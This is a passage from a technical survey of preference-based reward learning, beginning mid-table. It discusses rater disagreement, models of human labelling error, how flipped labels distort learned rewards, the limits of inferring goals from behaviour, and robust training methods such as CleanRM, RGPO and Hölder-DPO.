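| Change | Intended model | People (changed group / control group) | Answers fitted the model better? | Better policies learned? |
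|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
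| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Showing teachers the numbers worked well, but a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward and wouldn't need the teachers. Training the teachers is more practical. It made their answers fit partial return better, but the learned policies got worse, which the team attributes to partial return's failure to identify the right reward, so getting teachers to follow a model closely is useful only if the model makes their answers informative about the reward.

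Training people to use regret had no measurable effect on how they judged the new game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return, so the calculations may have tired them. They also had less room to improve, because regret already fitted untrained people's judgements better than partial return fitted those of trained people. That fit further supports regret as a description of what people do naturally, though the evidence comes from the same research group and a similar kind of task.

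The p-values make the smaller effects look more certain than they are. The tests treat every preference as independent, but about ten people in each group gave around 50 preferences each, and one person's answers are likely to resemble one another. Asking people which path they would prefer to start with also unintentionally made their answers fit regret significantly better.

The team says that these methods change how people express their preferences, not what they want. It could check the results of its experiments because it had told participants what each outcome was worth. A designer trying to learn a teacher's own preferences would have no such check, and a question about immediate outcomes might lead the teacher to leave out something they care about.

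Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. With a lottery, for example, people could answer that winning is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner could use both answers, as long as each was labelled with the question it belonged to.

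## Statistical models of human error and the cost of getting them wrong

Any method that learns from comparisons includes an assumption about how teachers make mistakes. The usual one is the logistic choice model, in which mistakes are common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. How well this model fits depends on how often real teachers contradict themselves and each other, and on which comparisons they do so.

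### How often raters agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more often about law and regulation than about the arts. This figure need not be a practical upper limit for models trained on these labels, although the paper treats it as one. If experts disagree only because each of them sometimes makes a mistake, agreement of 71.4% means that each picks the better report about 83% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would then match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time.

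Raters agree less when a task has no clear right answer. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three raters chose among four labels, and all three agreed 39% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), raters chose the better of two research proposals, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

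One exception is *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the scores of nine people rating language-model answers. The choice of answers may explain part of the contrast, since scores correlate strongly when some answers are obviously good and others obviously bad.

Raters also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and picked the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The logistic model predicts this pattern, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. If every change of mind were a random slip, the 68% rate would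 mean that each answer matched the person's settled opinion about 80% of the time. The scale also allowed ties, so some people may have moved from a preference to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

People can disagree without being careless. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of model answers were. They agreed poorly about similarity of meaning (alpha of 0.33), but each rater's scores stayed stable when the same pair was shown again in reverse order. The raters probably had different but consistent ideas of what counts as similar.

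In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers don't express a preference. They draw on research from the 1960s in which people gave almost random answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion. Other people form a view on the spot, influenced by the wording or the order of the options. A rater may also have a steady opinion about a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal the misunderstanding.

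In two datasets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency pushed scores in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points out of 100. Leaving out any group of raters would overturn some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. They accept that many judgements reflect stable preferences, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer.

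### Five kinds of mistake

Researchers have described the mistakes in comparisons in several ways, which require a learner to know more or less about the teacher.

| Error model | When the teacher picks the worse option | What the learner must know to correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise | More often when the scores are close: 38% of the time for a gap of 0.5, 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.25% for a gap of 6 | How score gaps translate into mistakes |
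| Uniform flips | Equally often for every pair | One error rate |
| Short-sightedness | When the better clip earned most of its reward early on | How quickly early moments lose their influence |
| Feature-dependent errors | More often when the behaviour has some visible property, such as jerky movement | Which property matters, and how much |
| Item-dependent errors | At a different rate for each item | A separate rate for every item |

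Logistic noise and uniform flips differ most on easy comparisons. A teacher with logistic noise almost never prefers a broken glass to a whole one, while a teacher with uniform flips makes that mistake as often as any other.

A short-sighted teacher can prefer the clip with the lower total reward. Suppose one clip earns 3 points in its first step and nothing in the next two, while another earns nothing in its first two steps and 2 points in its third. A teacher who gives the last step full weight, and each earlier step half the weight of the one after it, values the first clip at 0.75 and the second at 2. Under the logistic model, they will choose the second about 78% of the time.

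### What random flips do to learned scores

Uniform flips seem harmless by comparison, because they favour neither option. But they still distort what the learner infers. Suppose a teacher's choices follow the logistic model exactly, and a faulty program then swaps one label in ten at random. If the teacher prefers the better option with probability p, the learner sees that preference with probability

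q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

For a score gap of 2, p is 88.1% and q is 80.5%. A learner that assumes no flips finds the gap that would explain 80.5%:

ln(0.805 / 0.195) ≈ 1.4

For a true gap of 6, p is 99.75%, q is 89.8% and the learned gap is about 2.2. However large the true gap is, q cannot exceed 90%, so the learned gap cannot exceed ln 9 (also about 2.2).

The better option still scores higher, so the distortion does no harm if the learner only has to pick one of the two. It matters when the learner has to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss. Suppose that putting a fragile glass away is worth 2 points more than leaving it in the sink, and breaking it is worth 6 points less. The robot should try only if the chance of breaking the glass is below 25%. If the robot learned both differences by comparing each outcome with leaving the glass in the sink, using the flipped labels,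 it would accept a risk of up to 39%. More comparisons with the same error rate would not help.

A learner that knows the error rate can correct for it by calculating p = (q − 0.1)/0.8 before inferring the gap. But assuming too much error can be as harmful as assuming too little. If the learner makes this correction when there are no flips, it turns a gap of 2 into 3.7. With a gap of 6, the teacher picks the better option more often than the learner's model allows, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

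### From B-Pref to feature-dependent errors

In 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues published *B-Pref*, a benchmark that gave researchers a common set of flawed teachers. The teachers are programs that know the task's true reward. They give each clip a score

f = β Σ γ^(H − t) r(t)

and choose between two clips with the logistic model. Here r(t) is the reward at step t and H is the length of the clip. A lower β makes the choices more random, and a γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted. Other versions swap some answers at random, skip some comparisons or call close ones equal.

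Random mistakes in 10% of the answers were enough to make learners perform poorly. Lindner and El-Assady call the benchmark a promising step, but point out that it contains no human data and doesn't draw on research into cognitive biases.

Later algorithms tried to find the wrong labels. RIME, published in 2024, compares each label with its reward model's current prediction. It trains on labels that roughly match and reverses some of those that don't. It was designed for errors that are equally likely on every label, and it performs well when up to 30% of labels are flipped.

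In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that follow a pattern. A program gave correct preferences between clips of simulated walking and running robots, and they then flipped 10% to 40% of these preferences according to different rules. The table shows the final return, averaged over five runs, with 30% of the preferences flipped.

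| Which labels the team flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with similar movements and nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

RIME usually handled patterned errors worse than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but mostly better on Walker. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest difference was on HalfCheetah, where the score fell from 473 to 182 when the errors were on pairs that the reward model could barely tell apart. RIME detects wrong labels by checking whether they contradict a confident prediction, and the reward model's predictions for these pairs are not confident.

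The team flipped every label whose predicted score gap was below a cut-off, so the teacher was wrong about all of them. This makes the test harsher than it sounds, because a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would be right about half the time.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three algorithms that don't try to remove errors. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the Quadruped tests. They take this as evidence that explicit denoising may fail. But if all four algorithms were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did worse than that only on HalfCheetah.

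Patterned errors can be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model labeled preferences for a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, barely better than guessing. The learner still achieved a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where preferring the worse one barely misleads the learner.

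All the errors in these tests came from programs or models. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips of a robot arm opening a window and asked which clip did more for the task. People clearly preferred clips from later in the attempt, such as the arm pulling the handle rather than reaching for it.

Whether this is an error depends on what people were judging. The clips came from an expert policy, so each one showed good behaviour for its stage and had little or no regret. A learner that assumed people judged by regret would therefore predict nearly random choices. But someone who judged by how close the robot was to finishing would reasonably favour the later clip, and the instructions may have encouraged that. If the learner treats such choices as judgments of the robot's movements, it will rate pulling above reaching, even though the robot must reach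 the handle before it can pull.

### Separate error rates for items and raters

If the chance of a mistake varies from item to item, a learner needs more than one overall error rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two rates for each language-model answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. They work with labels on single answers instead of comparisons, because users supply these naturally through clicks and likes. The method replaces a label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

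(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.1 and ν at 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. On average, these values give the correct reward. A good answer gets a "good" label 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A bad answer gets one 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

The method can't estimate μ and ν from the noisy labels alone, so it also needs a small set of labels that somebody has checked. It adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels match the checked ones as closely as possible across answers with similar content. It measures this match by optimal transport, which is the least total change needed to turn one collection of labelled answers into the other. A reward model then trains with a loss function that makes the same correction.

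Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They treated the existing labels as correct, set aside 5% as the checked set and corrupted the rest, using a separate model's predictions to set how likely each label was to flip. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels did worse than one that always predicts the average (an R² of −0.187). CleanRM reached 0.343, compared with 0.291 for the best other method. When a single error rate replaced the separate ones, CleanRM's score fell to 0.100.

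So separate error rates matter a great deal when errors differ between items, but the experiment built in that difference, so it can't show that human errors follow the same pattern. CleanRM was best by squared error but not by absolute error, where at least one rival did better on each dataset. Even so, a model fine-tuned with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a standard safety test, compared with 0.749 for the best rival and 0.665 with no correction.

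Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use real human disagreements to estimate how reliable each rater is. In their method, RGPO, every comparison has a hidden true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a table with the probability that they give each answer when a given answer is true. RGPO alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the tables, much as Yamagata and colleagues did for several teachers, but without a task reward to check the estimates against.

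A rater's reliability is the average probability that they give the true answer. RGPO drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and trains on the rest with direct preference optimisation or a similar method. It gives somewhat more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With the scaling the team preferred, an evenly split comparison has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88.

The team used 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters from the MultiPref dataset and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They combined RGPO with three training methods and two language models and measured each combination in three ways. Of the 36 scores, 32 rose, 15 of them significantly, and none of the other four fell by more than about 1 point. For example, one model's win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, and another's win rate in general conversation rose from 69% to 85%.

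Humans labeled the data in this study, but language models judged the results. Using the weights with ordinary majority labels gave little or no improvement, so the better estimates of the true answers mattered more than the weighting. RGPO also classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, instead of 12%, so part of the gain could come from discarding hard cases. To check this, the team dropped the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about, which helped less than RGPO did.

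HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated each position in the list of ratings as a person. More importantly, RGPO measures reliability by agreement with other raters. If 70% of a household wants glasses in the cupboard and 30% wants them on the worktop, the method will rate the second group as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say the hidden answer is only a statistical summary of diverse opinions, but it still guides the training.

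### Whether goals can be separated from mistakes

A learner with no checked labels and no other raters for comparison has to work out the teacher's mistakes from the teacher's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions.

They describe a person with two unknowns: a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is the way they turn wants into actions, including all their biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy:

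π = p(R)

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose someone always puts the glass on the worktop. They may want it there and be good at getting what they want. They may want it in the cupboard but be too lazy to open the door. Or they may hate seeing glasses on the worktop but always do the opposite of what they want. Their behaviour is the same in all three cases, so no amount of watching can show which explanation is right.

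Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to identify what they want, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational. In another, they want the opposite and are perfectly irrational. In a third, they want nothing and simply follow their policy. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of the person's goals and weaknesses has to contain more.

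The result applies to praise and comparisons too, since giving feedback is also behaviour. Some explanations are still more believable than others. People routinely rule out absurd ones by assuming that others broadly want what they say they want and make familiar kinds of mistakes. A learner needs similar assumptions, and its designer has to supply them.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how well a learner can infer rewards from weak assumptions about human biases. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. To get round the impossibility result, one version of the method used some tasks with known rewards, and another started from the assumption that people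 plan nearly perfectly.

Learning the bias could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit. The team recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming everything in advance. Better networks might now reduce these errors, but some assumptions would still be needed.

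A learner's model of its teacher is misspecified when it doesn't match the teacher's real behaviour, and the effects can be harmless or disastrous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies cases where the learner is wrong about which options the person had. If someone leaves a glass on the worktop because they can't reach the cupboard, a robot that assumes they could have reached it will infer that they prefer the worktop. Some of these errors made no difference on average, while others led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

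In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The flipped labels show how this can happen. The flips never change the probability of a choice by more than 10 percentage points, yet they make a gap of 6, 20 or 100 look like one of about 2.2. Hong and colleagues also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so even a small improvement in the model reduces the worst-case error.

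### Assumptions that help

One way designers can supply the missing assumptions is to fix the form of the bias and estimate only a few numbers, such as how quickly a short-sighted teacher forgets. This requires little data, but it fails if the form is wrong, as when a learner assumed that silence meant approval and its teacher used it to mean disapproval.

Instead of training teachers to fit a model, a designer who knows of a bias can choose questions that avoid it. People tend to prefer clips from later stages of a task, so Luan and colleagues compare clips from the same stage. The bias then affects both clips about equally, leaving a judgement of the movements. Nobody has to define the stages, because the method estimates how far apart two clips are by how easily the robot gets from one situation to the other. In a simulated task with 100 stages, this taught the learner faster than comparing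 clips regardless of stage.

Assumptions about human error can also come from checked labels. CleanRM depends on them, and the known rewards in the experiments by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues served the same purpose. Checked labels work well where an expert can determine the right answer, for example by confirming that an assistant moved a meeting to the wrong time. They are harder to find for questions about harm or tone, where Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every rater has a stable preference to check.

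Different kinds of feedback can also make up for each other's gaps. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat a demonstration, a comparison, a correction and an emergency stop as four ways of preferring one course of behaviour to another. They describe each course by a list of features Φ, such as the distance travelled, and the reward by a weight w for each feature. If the teacher makes no mistakes, every preference rules out some weights:

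w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one implies that the action shown was better than every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because the teacher can compare any two behaviours, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

Even unlimited feedback in one setting can leave the reward uncertain. If the quickest route through a kitchen is also the quietest, a robot can't learn whether its teacher cares about speed or noise. Larian and colleagues select several settings that separate such features and choose feedback within each. In their experiments, the learned rewards worked better in new settings than rewards from feedback spread evenly. But all four interpretations assume that the teacher chooses according to the reward, so the method resolves uncertainty about what the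 teacher wants but not about how they make mistakes. To learn about mistakes, the robot would need kinds of feedback that are prone to different errors.

The remaining option is to make training less sensitive to wrong labels without modelling the teacher in detail. Several variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO) do this by changing the loss. Two of them use a guess c at the share of flipped labels:

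cDPO loss = (1 − c) × loss(label) + c × loss(opposite label)

R-DPO loss = [(1 − c) × loss(label) − c × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2c)

cDPO and R-DPO differ by a sign and a scaling factor but have opposite effects. In the earlier example, flipping 10% of the labels reduced a gap of 2 to 1.4. With c at 0.1, cDPO reduces the gap further, to about 1.1, which makes the model more cautious. R-DPO restores it to 2, which corrects the error as long as c is right and the flips are uniform.

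Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, point out that neither loss stops a badly wrong label from influencing the model. Ordinary DPO gives the most influence to the labels that the model assigns the lowest probability. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's influence by the model's probability for that label, raised to a power γ (usually 2). A label with a probability of 1% then keeps a ten-thousandth of its influence, while one with a probability of 60% keeps about a third.

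The team flipped up to 40% of the labels at random in several datasets, and Hölder-DPO did better than the other losses. With 40% flipped in a set of multilingual conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 63%, compared with 58% for ordinary DPO. Uniform flips like these are the easiest kind to recognise as outliers. If most raters make the same mistake, the model will learn it, and the few correct labels will look like the outliers.

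Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong. In Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, it estimated that about 25% were wrong before any labels were deliberately flipped. That figure is uncertain because the estimate depends on the parameter γ. In a test on film reviews where 40% of the labels were wrong, the method estimated 24% with γ at 2 and 44% with γ at 8.

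Removing the suspect labels from Anthropic's dataset improved the models trained on it, as judged by GPT-4. Many of the removed pairs were answers to harmful requests that a model should refuse. Often both answers supplied the requested information, so raters had to choose between two bad options.
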